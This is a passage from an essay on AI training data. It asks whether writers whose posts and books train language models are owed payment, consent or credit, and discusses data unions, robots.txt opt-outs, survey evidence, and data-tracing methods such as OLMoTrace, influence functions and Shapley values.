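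A toy calculation shows how much turns on this. Say that the corpus contains N posts the size of Ruth's and that the value of the model grows as the natural logarithm of N, so that every doubling of the corpus adds the same amount:

value = ln(N), so one more post adds about 1/N

With 100 billion posts, the value is about 25. If the developer paid each writer for the difference her own post made, each would receive one 100-billionth, and together they would receive 1, or 4 per cent of the value. The other 96 per cent would go to no writer, because the method treats every post as if it were added after all the others.

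So if people have a claim only to the difference each made individually, the developer keeps nearly everything the writers achieved jointly. The test that rules out Ruth's claim would also rule out most of the company's, because several companies have trained similar models on much the same public text, and the world would have been only slightly different if one of them had never existed.

Training also differs from Parfit's cases because a single organisation, the developer, uses the whole corpus at once. His puzzles arise because many people each do a tiny amount, and it is hard to say what any one of them did. In his best-known case, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases every victim's pain imperceptibly. Parfit needed an argument to show that any of them did wrong, but he would not have needed one if a single torturer had pressed all the buttons.

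Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, discusses sets of acts that together bring about more than enough harm, and observes that an act can belong to such a set through a causal link to the harm other than its marginal contribution. Ruth's post can belong to the group of contributions in a similar way, because the training program adjusted the model in response to it, which it did not do for posts that the filters threw away. But the same is true of any spam that got through, so belonging to the group can't be enough to deserve a reward. Being jointly necessary can't be enough either, since the people who taught the writers to read were necessary too, and hardly anyone thinks that a developer owes them money. Parfit's cases don't show what else is required, because they are about what helpers should do, not what the people they help owe them in return.

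### Why small contributors might need a union

Jonker's *Is Data Labor?* (*Business Ethics Quarterly*, 2024) offers a different basis for the claim. Jonker begins with the ordinary idea of work and finds that it doesn't favour people who supply data. Joti, an investment analyst playing a video game to relax, can't very well tell her spouse that she is too busy to come to dinner, but Johan, who plays the same game professionally and is practising for a competition, can. We give work priority over other things, and expect pay and appreciation for it, because we think it important and effortful. Most data doesn't come from activities of that kind. A search query, for example, takes a moment and adds a negligible amount to the value of the resulting system.

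Jonker then argues that the law gives workers special protection because they bargain from a weak position. Nearly everyone needs a steady income, a firm can usually replace a worker more easily than a worker can replace a job, and an employer's authority is open-ended and easy to abuse. He finds the same pattern online. Nearly all internet users give up data, a platform loses almost nothing when one of them leaves, and it can later reuse the data for purposes that nobody foresaw. He therefore recommends exploring protections like those of labour law, particularly data unions and data strikes.

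The sceptic concludes from the smallness of Ruth's contribution that she has no claim, while Jonker concludes that she needs others to bargain alongside her. His argument gives her a claim to fair terms but not to a particular sum. It applies less directly to her than to a Facebook user, because he is writing about people who have a continuing relationship with a platform. A strike by forum writers would need a legal right to have their posts deleted, and enforcement against developers who kept using them. Even then, it would affect only future models.

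Giving each person ownership of her own data could backfire. Jonker expects that most people would sell or give away their rights and end up roughly where they are now. *Labor as Capital*, a 2026 working paper by Cullen, Li and Li, studies workplaces where AI learns from monitoring employees, who may respond by withholding what they know. The workers preferred individual ownership of their data. In the paper's mathematical model, individual ownership stops the withholding, but each worker's data also strengthens the firm's bargaining position against the others, and all of them may end up worse off. Collective ownership gives the best result in the model. Professional writers face a similar problem. A translator who sells her old translations to a developer helps build a system that may push down every translator's rates, and each of her colleagues has the same reason to sell.

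In Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data*, Matt Prewitt imagines a law under which coalitions bargain with platforms on behalf of millions of people. Members control a coalition by voting and can leave for another. Prewitt thinks it is wrong to describe data as individually owned, because data is valuable mainly for what it reveals about other people. P2P Foundation's *Data Coalitions* quotes him comparing individual ownership of data to thousands of people owning different threads in one fabric. Ruth's post is about her brother, and a coalition of writers would not protect him, because it could vote to sell the post and he would have no vote.

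The toy calculation also suggests that such a coalition would be weaker than its size implies. Reaching 100 billion posts takes about 37 doublings, so if half of all writers withdrew, the developer would lose one doubling, or less than 3 per cent of the value. But the calculation treats all posts as interchangeable, which they aren't. A much smaller group that controlled nearly all recent medical writing in Danish could do more damage to a model's ability in Danish medicine by withholding that writing. Bargaining power therefore comes mostly from being hard to replace. Professional guilds might benefit from such unions, but people who post on one of many forums for carers would need a good deal of help from the law.

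### Writing as a common inheritance

A rival view starts from the same fact, that no single writer matters much, but concludes that nobody should receive wages, because human writing as a whole made the models possible. *Is it okay?*, by the novelist Robin Sloan (2025), is the most careful popular treatment of this view. Sloan sees the question as one about "humanity's common inheritance", and he begins by ruling out each side's favourite argument. Defenders of training may not compare it to human learning, because no reader could answer a million people at once, and critics may not rely on copyright.

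Sloan calls the corpus "Everything", short for everything that developers can get online plus, probably, some pirated material. He thinks it supplies close to 90 per cent of a model's value, with software and hardware supplying the rest, though he would accept an even split. He also argues that it has no substitute, because only a model that has already learned from Everything can make sense of the newly commissioned or machine-made text that developers also train on. Training produces something new and powerful but leaves Everything unchanged.

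Sloan thinks whether that is acceptable depends on what the technology is used for. If it is mainly used to produce writing and other media that crowd out human work, he thinks it is not okay, because it undermines the commons it was built on. If it might deliver what he calls "super science", such as cures for many diseases, he thinks it is okay, even if it ruins the arts as we know them, since he expects artists to find new forms. In early 2025 he put the chance of super science between 10 and 50 per cent, with the friction of the physical world as his main reason for doubt. He judged image generators probably not okay and models such as Claude probably okay. He found translation a compelling use and considered the case for writing code more or less settled.

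He said that a few years would show whether scientists were reporting real results, and by that test the news since then has been good for developers. In November 2026, Sloan (2026) praised the note in which Levent Alpöge announced a proof, made with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. But a proof doesn't face the physical obstacles he had in mind, so it is weaker evidence about cures.

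The web developer Baldur Bjarnason objects that Sloan treats a model as though it were all of writing, when a model is not the same thing as its training data. The distinction matters for any proposal to repay the public with cheap access to a model, because people would receive a useful product but not the writing it was trained on.

Sloan says super science should flow back into the commons and mentions possible policies to share the value more evenly, but he does not describe them or say that developers owe anybody money. The argument for a public return needs a further step, which Thomas Paine took for land in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). Paine thought the earth was originally common property, and that a landowner could keep the value of his improvements but owed the community rent for the ground. The rent would fund a lump sum for everyone at 21 and a pension from 50. In the same way,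 a developer might keep the value its engineers and chips added and pay the public for the rest.

This view has clear advantages over wages. No one has to measure Ruth's contribution. It includes her brother, and people who have never written anything online, whose speech has shaped the language as much as anyone's. It also accounts for the dead, who wrote much of what is valuable in the corpus and can't collect a wage.

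The common property argument is less convincing for a novel published last year. The novelist didn't leave it to humanity, and calling it common property assumes what she disputes. The public is also hard to identify. Writers all over the world contributed to these models, but if the United States taxed its AI companies and paid the money to Americans, a Kenyan who had written thousands of useful posts would get nothing. Jonker adds that a state payment such as a basic income would leave platforms still free to set their own terms. Lanier objects to basic income more strongly. He thinks it puts everybody on the dole to preserve the myth of a machine that needs no people, and that bad actors would try to seize control of the system that paid it.

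### Free use, motives and who collects

Many writers already use the models that their writing helped to train, often without paying. This is a strong reply to a demand for money from someone like Ruth, since a few useful answers about caring for her brother are probably worth more to her than any plausible share of the proceeds. But people who contributed nothing get the same benefit, so it doesn't acknowledge her contribution. If a restaurant had been picking herbs from a neighbour's garden, letting her eat there like any other customer would not settle what it owed her. Access to the models also does little for a translator who has lost half her income, or for a writer who never uses them.

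Another objection is that payment might discourage people from sharing. The British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying blood donors can drive out people who give for the sake of others, and the same could happen on a forum where people answer strangers out of kindness. Lanier and Weyl expect the opposite, that paid contributors would supply better data. Sloan's essay gives a reason to doubt this. He hypothesizes that the value of Everything comes from people having written it for their own varied reasons, and that a corporate email composed for a training set has less "grain" than a real one. If he is right, the danger lies in paying by the word for new text, which would also tempt people to flood forums with filler. Paying for text that people wrote years ago can't change why they wrote it, and a payment that supported the forum as a whole would give no individual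 a reason to post more.

The most practical objection is that the money may never reach the writers. A developer willing to pay can buy the posts from the forum company and give the users nothing. Forum users also contribute as moderators, who help determine which posts survive to be scraped. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that moderators' unpaid work is worth millions of dollars a year to companies like Reddit. Breaking up the largest platforms wouldn't necessarily help, in Jonker's view, because a smaller platform can also do without any particular user. A union or trust could keep the money for itself, and even an honest one would have to decide how to divide it among its members, a question that Noema's *Data As Labor* leaves open.

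## Asking permission: consent, terms of service and opt-outs

A developer can get permission to use Ruth's forum post from the forum company without asking Ruth, just as it can pay the company without paying her. Whether the company's permission is enough depends on what consent requires.

Doctors, lawyers and researchers who work with human subjects apply roughly the same conditions for consent. The person must know what she is agreeing to, and she must be able to refuse without losing something she couldn't reasonably be expected to give up. Her agreement covers a specific purpose, so a patient who lets a dentist pull one tooth hasn't agreed to have another pulled. If the use continues over time, she must be able to withdraw. European data protection law sets much the same conditions for companies that rely on consent to use personal data, and it requires that withdrawing be as easy as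 agreeing.

Nobody needs Ruth's consent to read her post, so these conditions won't matter to someone who thinks training is just a kind of reading. Goetze gave the best reason to ask, which is that people shared their writing on an understanding that didn't include building models. If that is even partly convincing, it matters whether the existing channels amount to asking.

Withdrawal is the hardest condition to meet, given how hard it is to remove a text from a finished model.

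### Terms, contracts and settings

Everyone who posts on Reddit grants the company a licence over what she writes, including "the right to use Your Content to train AI and machine learning models". Dr_Jeff (2026) quotes this clause in *Your personal data is used for automated decision-making, profiling or AI training*, an entry on a website where volunteers annotate terms of service. Reddit's terms are better than the ones Ruth accepted, which probably never mentioned AI, but they are poor in every other respect. Hardly anyone reads such terms. A user who objects can only leave Reddit, and with it the people she talks to there. The licence could cover almost any model. Deleting a post does not remove the copies that developers already hold. Platforms also tend to reserve the right to change their terms and to treat continued use as agreement, so a person can "agree" to something new without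 doing anything.

Users sometimes push back. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the Texas Law Review, describes how Adobe updated the terms of its design software to say that it could access customers' content by automated and manual methods. Customers took this as preparation for AI training, and Adobe had to explain more than once that it had no such plan. Procreate, a drawing app, now advertises its refusal to use generative AI. But these companies have paying customers who can take their money elsewhere, while Ruth's forum earns nothing from her directly, and she goes there because the other carers do.

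A publishing contract comes closer to real consent. Gero, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, interviewed 33 novelists, poets, essayists and fan fiction writers in the United States and Canada. One romance novelist compared AI training to foreign rights, which a book contract lets the author sell or keep separately. A contract that treated training this way would tell the author what she was agreeing to and for what purpose, and a fixed term would let her get out. But established novelists in the study worried that beginners, who can't bargain, might sign away rights they would badly want back once they were known. Nobody offered such a clause for most of the books already in training corpora. When one novelist found a book in Books3, a pirated collection, and complained to an agent, the agent replied that he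 had received the same email dozens of times that week.

Chat products are the easiest case, because the developer has an account for each user and could ask them directly. In autumn 2025, the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini used conversations for training unless the user turned a setting off, while OpenAI left its business customers out by default. Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train on ordinary users' chats by default. It then asked them to choose, in a window where the switch that gave permission was already on. Users lose nothing by refusing and can change their minds about future training, so these settings pass two tests that Reddit's terms fail. But when the switch starts on, people who never looked at it are recorded as agreeing. European data protection law doesn't count a pre-ticked box as consent, though companies can sometimes rely on other legal grounds.

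Some novelists now refuse AI training in advance, on their books' copyright pages. *Don't train your model on my novel* describes these notices, which resemble Penguin Random House's and typically also say that the author wrote the book without generative AI. A sizeable minority of recent novels carry one, across many genres and in both self-published and traditionally published books. The notices probably have no legal force. They do give self-published authors control over the statement, a condition that other channels fail most often.

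Overlooking such a page among millions of books was once a fair excuse, but it is a poor one for a company that sells a program able to read a copyright page and explain it. The law is less clear. The EU's opt-out rule for online works refers to "machine-readable means", and Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, reports that courts disagree about whether an ordinary sentence qualifies. A Hamburg court remarked in 2024 that it might, and the appeal court called the question disputed. Germany requires machine-readable form, while Slovakia's law requires no particular form.

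### How robots.txt works

For websites the usual way to refuse is robots.txt. The convention dates from 1994, when site owners wanted to tell cooperative crawlers from disruptive ones. The site's operator puts a plain text file at a fixed address at the top of the domain. A crawler that follows the convention fetches this file before anything else, looks for rules addressed to its own name, and skips whatever they rule out. These lines turn away GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training text, and admit everyone else:

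```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

If a site has no robots.txt file, a crawler may assume that it can visit any page. Nothing enforces the rules in the file, and a crawler can ignore them or give a false name. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) reviews research suggesting that the big developers' crawlers mostly comply. In June 2024 journalists reported that the crawler of Perplexity, an AI search company, did not. A month later, 26 of the sites tracked in that paper changed their files to block Perplexity's crawler from every page, where before they had blocked it from only some. Some sites go further, and their servers send nothing to visitors that identify themselves as AI crawlers.

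Like Ruth, some other writers can't edit the file that covers their work. A novelist can't edit a pirate site's file, and a blogger on a hosted platform usually gets whatever file the platform writes.

The file can also list only crawlers' names and the parts of a site they may visit. It can't specify purposes, or conditions such as "ask me first" or "universities only". An operator who welcomes search engines but not AI training therefore depends on companies to use a different name for each. Google offers a separate name, Google-Extended, for this. Common Crawl has a single crawler, CCBot, so a site that blocks it to keep out AI developers also disappears from an archive that historians and other researchers use. The operator also has to know the crawlers' names. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compiled a list of 63 AI crawlers, but no list can include those that haven't launched yet.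 An Amsterdam court decided in 2024 that a file excluding only certain AI crawlers wasn't enough to reserve a publisher's rights.

Newer signals let site operators specify which uses of their pages they allow. In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for millions of sites, introduced a line that operators can add to robots.txt, such as "search=yes, ai-train=no". Another standard, the TDM Reservation Protocol, was designed for refusing automated analysis, but almost nobody uses it.

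Blocking a crawler in robots.txt does not remove pages that were collected earlier. A crawler that visited a site in 2016 followed the file as it stood then, and no site was blocking GPTBot, which OpenAI announced only in 2023. Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots, and developers build corpora from many years of them, so a newspaper that refuses AI crawlers today can still appear in a corpus many times.

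A robots.txt file applies to one domain, so it doesn't cover copies of a text on other sites. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took FineWeb-Edu, a large public collection of educational web pages, and removed every page from sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025. Documents that shared a 50-token passage with New York Times articles made up 0.354 per cent of the collection before the removal and 0.267 per cent afterwards, so about three quarters of the overlap remained. Much of it was on other sites that had republished the articles.

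### Applying today's refusals to old pages

Developers can do something about the past, and one group has. Apertus is a family of language models that researchers at two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, describe how they treated refusals:

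1. They ranked websites by how much text each supplied to two big collections drawn from Common Crawl, and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages.
2. They fetched each site's robots.txt as it stood in January 2025.
3. They checked it for blocks against a list of AI crawlers, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, ByteDance and Common Crawl itself.
4. If a site blocked even one of them, they deleted its pages from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.

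They lost about 8 per cent of the English text and 4 per cent of the rest.

The rule was generous to site owners who had refused. It excluded a site completely even if the site had blocked only ByteDance's crawler, which the Swiss team had nothing to do with. It also gave site owners something close to a right to withdraw until the day training started. It was less generous to sites that had gone quiet, because the team assumed permission when it could not find a robots.txt file. If Ruth's forum closed in 2019, nobody is left to write a file for it, and her post stays in. The check also missed small sites outside the top million and republished copies.

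Hernández-Cano and colleagues also took the rare step of publishing the scripts for rebuilding the corpus, so outsiders can work out what was in it. They point out that companies releasing downloadable models often reveal little about the training text beyond its token count. That makes consent impossible, because a writer who doesn't know that a developer used her work can't refuse or complain. The novelist who wrote to an agent about Books3 could do so only because journalists at The Atlantic had examined the collection in 2023.

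The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Ruth could learn from a list of the main websites that her forum was used, but not whether her post survived the filters. If developers published the entire corpus, she could find out, but anyone who downloaded it could also read her brother's story. A tool for searching the corpus by web address or passage seems a better compromise. Ruth could check for her own post, and a stranger would have to know roughly what it said to find it.

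### Who sets the signals

Even if developers obeyed every opt-out signal they found, they would still need to know whose wishes they were obeying, and until recently nobody had measured this on a large scale. Marcin Lawenda, of the Poznan Supercomputing and Networking Center, crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German website listed in Common Crawl's records in October 2026, and reached 3.4 million sites. He collected everything on them that could count as an opt-out and compared each file with the templates that web companies use, to see who had written it.

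Few sites refuse AI training, with the share ranging from 0.70 per cent in Germany to 3.82 per cent in the Czech Republic. This difference mostly reflects one company's decision rather than national attitudes. Shoptet, which hosts online shops, added a line refusing AI training to its customers' files between early August and mid-September 2026. Shop owners can change the setting, but about 60 per cent of the Czech and Slovak shops carry the line. It accounts for 78 per cent of the opt-outs on the Czech list and 70 per cent on the Slovak one. Without it, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84 per cent.

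Comparing companies shows how much the default affects whether sites block AI crawlers. IdoSell blocks them unless the shop owner says otherwise, and 95 per cent of the Polish shops it hosts have the block. Squarespace has a similar setting that owners must turn on themselves, and 0.19 per cent of its sites use it. For Cloudflare's equivalent, the figure is at most 2.1 per cent.

Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". The concentration is weaker outside the Common Crawl lists, though. Common Crawl doesn't record sites that block its crawler, so lists built from it leave out many of the people who object most. When Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry, 4.3 per cent of the reachable ones opted out, against 2.9 per cent on the list. Platform defaults made up 30 per cent of these opt-outs, and files that seem to belong to individual sites made up 47 per cent. In Poland,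 Hungary and Germany, individual files were the most common kind even on the lists. Popular sites opt out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as obscure ones, as one would expect if opting out takes time and some technical knowledge.

A Shoptet shopkeeper who has never heard of the setting has neither refused nor agreed to training. A developer that ignores his opt-out because he didn't consciously choose it can't consistently rely on permissions that nobody consciously gave, and those cover nearly all of the web. If the developer leaves out a shop whose owner wouldn't have minded, it loses some product descriptions, whereas training on the work of someone who did mind is hard to undo.

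Even a deliberate refusal may not reflect the writer's wishes. Ruth's forum might block crawlers to protect its members or to charge AI developers for access, and its robots.txt file would look the same in either case.

### What obeying costs a model

Developers might say that they can't afford to honour refusals, because good models need the text. Fan and colleagues tested this. They define the "data compliance gap" as

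gap = score of a model trained on everything − score of a model trained without the sites that opted out

Researchers trained two models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters and on 100 billion tokens. One used the full FineWeb-Edu dataset, and the other used a version without sites that blocked AI crawlers, which was 8 per cent smaller. Across ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full dataset averaged 42.5 per cent and the one trained on the smaller version averaged 42.8. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, most of which may not have opted out, the average was 42.6.

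The gap on general knowledge was about zero. But the model trained without opted-out pages did noticeably worse on facts that come in tables and lists, and on questions altered to mislead it. Medicine was the other exception. In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues took models trained only on permitted text and added some of the missing pages back for the last stage of training. After 1.7 trillion tokens, the medical pages raised the score on a test of biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding the news pages back made no consistent difference.

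These are small models; GPT-4 reportedly has about 1,200 times as many parameters. Small models do badly on some of these tests, which hides differences between them. On a test with five possible answers to each question, both models scored between 20 and 21 per cent, about what guessing would give. The slight lead of the model that respected opt-outs comes entirely from a test with two possible answers. On the other nine tests, the model trained on the full corpus led by about a third of a point. The gap on medical research questions appeared only in the longer training run, so a leading developer might well find a bigger one. The experiment reflects the opt-outs in place in January 2025, and more sites may have added them since.

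Fan and colleagues suspect that news mattered so little partly because other sites republish it. This helps the developer, but it means the experiment measured the effect of obeying robots.txt, not of leaving out everything the publishers wanted left out. A developer who honored those wishes would have to find and remove the copies too, and the model might lose more performance.

Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that developers need to ignore opt-outs. If a developer can honour them and lose almost nothing, it should. The result is also discouraging for writers who hoped that withdrawing their work would give them some power over developers. It does not show how much developers would lose under a rule that required permission first, which would remove far more than 8 per cent.

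### What people say they want

Surveys find a strong preference for asking permission. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 AI researchers and developers whether companies should be allowed to train on public data without copyright holders' explicit consent. Ninety per cent of the public were against it and 4 per cent were in favour, compared with 64 per cent and 31 per cent of the researchers and developers.

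The sample is small, and Loakman and Lin recruited it through university email lists, Reddit and a website where people fill in each other's surveys. Most respondents were European, over half were born between 1981 and 1996, and they answered in 2025. People with strong views about AI are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. Respondents also did not have to say whether they would still object if the rule meant worse models or higher prices. A gap of this size between two groups recruited in the same way is probably real, but the exact 90 per cent figure is less certain. Most of the practitioners also disapproved of how their industry gets its data.

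Gero and colleagues' interviews show what some writers would want if asked for permission. Few thought every use of their work needs permission. They expect other writers to learn from them, and one said nothing made her happier than seeing people make things out of her work. Training a model felt different to most of them, largely because of who was doing it and why. A poet said he would be much more interested in taking part if he knew what the result was for. Several would gladly contribute to a model for teaching people to read. A fantasy novelist would agree if nobody could use the model to compete with her, but thought people would lie about what they were writing.

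Some writers wanted their work included in training. One novelist was delighted to have influenced how a machine thinks, and considered this a better claim to a place in history than an encyclopedia entry. Writers from groups often underrepresented in both publishing and models saw a reason to contribute, and one said the models needed more diversity. Others would allow training on only some of their work. A poet would hold back recent pieces until he had got the value out of them. A writer who had published throughout a gender transition was happy for people to read the old essays online, where the date and setting were visible, but feared what a model might do with them without that context.

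The writers' answers depended on the developer, the purpose and the piece of writing, and a robots.txt file can express hardly any of this. It gives a yes-or-no signal from the host, which would misrepresent many of their answers whichever way it was set. One of the writers, a novelist and journalist, thought that getting everyone's consent was impractical. The study covered only thirty-three North American writers, found partly through the researchers' own contacts, so it doesn't show how common each view is. It also included no one like Ruth, who writes but doesn't think of herself as a writer.

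### Opt-out or opt-in

Under an opt-in rule, a developer could use a text only if someone had agreed beforehand. *Training AI on User-Generated Content* argues that American states should impose this rule for social platforms through consumer protection law. It finds European-style opt-outs inadequate for ordinary users, partly because an objection written on a profile page may not count as machine-readable. It also argues that creators' disgust at the practice is itself a reason to let them forbid it. This last argument is weak, because many authors are disgusted by hostile reviews and few people think they should be able to forbid them.

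A better argument for opt-in is that an opt-out puts the work on the people who know least. Ruth would have to learn that crawlers exist, find out which companies run them, and persuade her forum to edit a file, while the developer only has to carry on. If the surveys are roughly right, most people would rather developers asked, so treating silence as a yes goes against their wishes.

The main argument against requiring opt-in is that developers can't ask everyone. Many writers used a pseudonym on a site that has since closed, and many others have died. Opt-in would also favour companies whose users already have to accept their terms. A large platform could add a sentence to those terms and announce that a billion users had opted in, while a university team like the one behind Apertus would have to start from nothing. The people who opted in wouldn't be typical either, because advertisers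 and campaigners would be more likely to do it than someone busy caring for a drunk brother.

Lawenda's figures suggest that the default matters a great deal. When site owners have to turn a refusal on, at most about one in fifty does. If they turned permission on as rarely, an opt-in corpus would contain about 2 per cent of the web, against roughly 97 per cent or more under opt-out, even though the owners' opinions would be the same in both cases. Neither figure measures what site owners want, so a developer can't cite the small number of opt-outs as evidence that they are content.

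Opt-outs also affect the quality of training data, because reliable news sites use them more than misinformation sites do. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,369 news sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as reliable with 710 that it rates as sources of misinformation. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60.0 per cent of the reliable sites blocked at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. The figure for reliable sites was 23 per cent in September 2023. The worry is that models will learn more of their news from unreliable sites as reliable ones opt out.

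The real gap may be smaller than the difference between those two numbers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also visited the sites under the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, and 24.8 per cent of the reliable sites and 25.6 per cent of the others refused to send a page. They measured what sites declare and how servers respond, not what any developer trained on. Fan and colleagues examined a corpus and found that removing the sites that had opted out changed the mix of subjects only slightly, with slightly smaller shares of news and science and a slightly larger share of personal blogs.

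Developers don't have to train on everything that is open to them. They already throw away spam and badly written pages, and they don't owe a misinformation site a place in the corpus just because it allows crawlers. If a developer has too little good journalism, it can offer to license newspapers' work, but it can't reasonably use the quality of that work to justify ignoring their refusal.

The choice between opt-in and opt-out can depend on how easy it is to reach the writer. Where a developer or a host has an account for each writer, asking is easy and the case for opt-in is strong. Chat companies could leave training on a user's chats off until the user turns it on. Publishers also know how to reach their authors. When nobody can identify the writer of a page in a public archive, opt-out may be the best available rule, provided that developers apply it to old crawls, look for copies of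 the page, and accept a refusal written in ordinary language.

Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether they want to block AI crawlers. Lawenda describes such questions as a way to record an explicit decision. A forum could ask its members the same question when they register, let them answer separately for each post if they liked, and pass the answers on. Ruth would then have a say for the first time, but her brother still wouldn't, because he has never had an account.

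## Credit and tracing: naming writers and measuring their influence

The developer that trained on Ruth's post might owe her an acknowledgement, whether or not anyone asked her first. Credit means naming a writer or source, while tracing means estimating by computation which training texts influenced a model or one of its outputs. People easily confuse the two, partly because researchers call tracing "data attribution", while to a journalist or a librarian attribution means saying who wrote something.

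A developer could publish a list of the sites, books and named writers in its corpus without knowing how each affected the model, just as a historian can thank six archivists without working out how much of chapter four she owes to each. The developer would need provenance, the record of where each text came from, and part of that record is usually lost when the text is cleaned. Not being able to tell which text produced which sentence makes it hard to trace influence, but it doesn't justify leaving writers uncredited.

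Some reasons for crediting writers don't depend on how much their work influenced a model. Wikipedia's licence makes credit a condition of reuse, and many programmers share code on similar terms. Lawyers disagree about whether training triggers such conditions, but these writers clearly wanted credit in return. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, trace the legal right to credit outside the United States to the French tradition of authors' rights, which bases it on a writer's personal connection to her work rather than on how useful the work is to others. They also cite research showing that creative workers will give up some payment to get credit.

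A list of a billion names would be honest and would let writers find out that a developer had used their work, but it would do nothing for their reputations, because nobody would discover a novelist by reading it. Credit beside a particular answer would help them more. A chatbot can easily give that credit when it looks up a web page, because it has the page's address and can link to it. Crediting texts the model learned from in pretraining is much harder. Some researchers train models to cite their training texts, but with an ordinary model, a developer has to trace which texts influenced an answer before naming their writers.

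### Searching the corpus for the words

The most direct kind of tracing takes an answer and searches the corpus for the same words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training text. The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds every run of words in the answer that also appears, word for word, in the corpus. It drops any run that is part of a longer match or that crosses the end of a sentence.
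2. It keeps the most distinctive runs. To find them, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each run and picks the smallest products, which usually belong to runs that are long or contain rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the tests, it keeps 23.
3. It fetches up to ten documents containing each run.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and extracts that come from the same document.
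5. It ranks the documents by the words they share with the whole question and answer, with rare words counting for more.

The search covers 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds. It is this fast because the team sorted the corpus in advance, like the words in a dictionary, so the tool can go straight to the right place instead of reading everything.

A match proves that the corpus contains the words, but not that the writer deserves credit for them. In one example, OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story with the line "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the line in fan fiction about hobbits. Bilbo shouts the same words in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so the fan was very likely quoting. Liu and colleagues warn that users shouldn't treat the matching documents as causes of an answer or as citations for it.

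Matching also misses whatever the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but much worse than another method on snippets of more than 15, because each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents share. If a model learned something from Ruth and put it in other words, this kind of search would not trace it to her.

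### Estimating what would change without a text

An influence function estimates how an answer would change if the developer had trained the same model without one particular document. The direct way to find out is to train the model again without it, but that takes a whole training run for every document. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model instead. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a document z on an answer q in this form:

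influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- L is the loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient for the document: a list of slopes, one for each parameter, which shows how the error on z would change if that parameter moved slightly. ∇L(q) is the same list for the answer. Both use the parameters of the finished model.
- H, the Hessian, is a square table that records how steeply the average error over the whole corpus curves as the parameters move. H⁻¹ is its inverse, and multiplying by it does roughly what dividing by H would do if H were an ordinary number.
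- The small ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the multiplication gives a single score.

A positive score means that the model would have predicted the answer less well without the document.

A toy model with two parameters shows what H is for. Suppose the slopes are (2, 1) for the answer, (1, 0) for Ruth's post and (0, 1) for somebody else's. If we ignore H, multiply the matching entries and add them up, Ruth scores 2 and the other writer scores 1. Now suppose the error curves four times as steeply along the first parameter as along the second, so that H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Ruth's score becomes 2 × 1 ÷ 4 = 0.5, while the other writer's stays at 1. Ruth's score falls because the rest of the corpus largely determined the first parameter, which would have ended up near its current value without her post.

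For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would be a table with 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Sindlinger and colleagues give reasons to doubt the formula even if H could be computed exactly. It assumes that training continued until the error could fall no further, but developers usually stop earlier. Results also vary between training runs, so the effect of removing a single document is hard to distinguish from chance.

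### Shapley values and repeated facts

Even a perfect influence function would measure only the difference a text made given all the others, and by that measure Ruth contributed practically nothing. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed another measure in 1953, as a way to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it. It averages what a contributor adds over all the groups she could have joined. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) gives the formula, here for a contributor i:

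φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

The formula gives the average rise in value when contributor i joins, taken over every order in which the contributors could be added one at a time. The sum runs over every group S of the other contributors, including the empty group. There are n contributors, and |S| is the number in the group. V(S) is the value of a model trained only on that group's text, so the last bracket is what i adds by joining. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. An exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 6.

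Take three writers. A and B supply the same fact, C supplies a different one, and each fact that the model knows is worth 1. With all three the model is worth 2. If you leave out A, the model still learns the fact from B, so A's leave-one-out score is 0, and B's is 0 for the same reason. If you leave out C the model loses a fact, so C scores 1. For the Shapley values, there are six orders to average:

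| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

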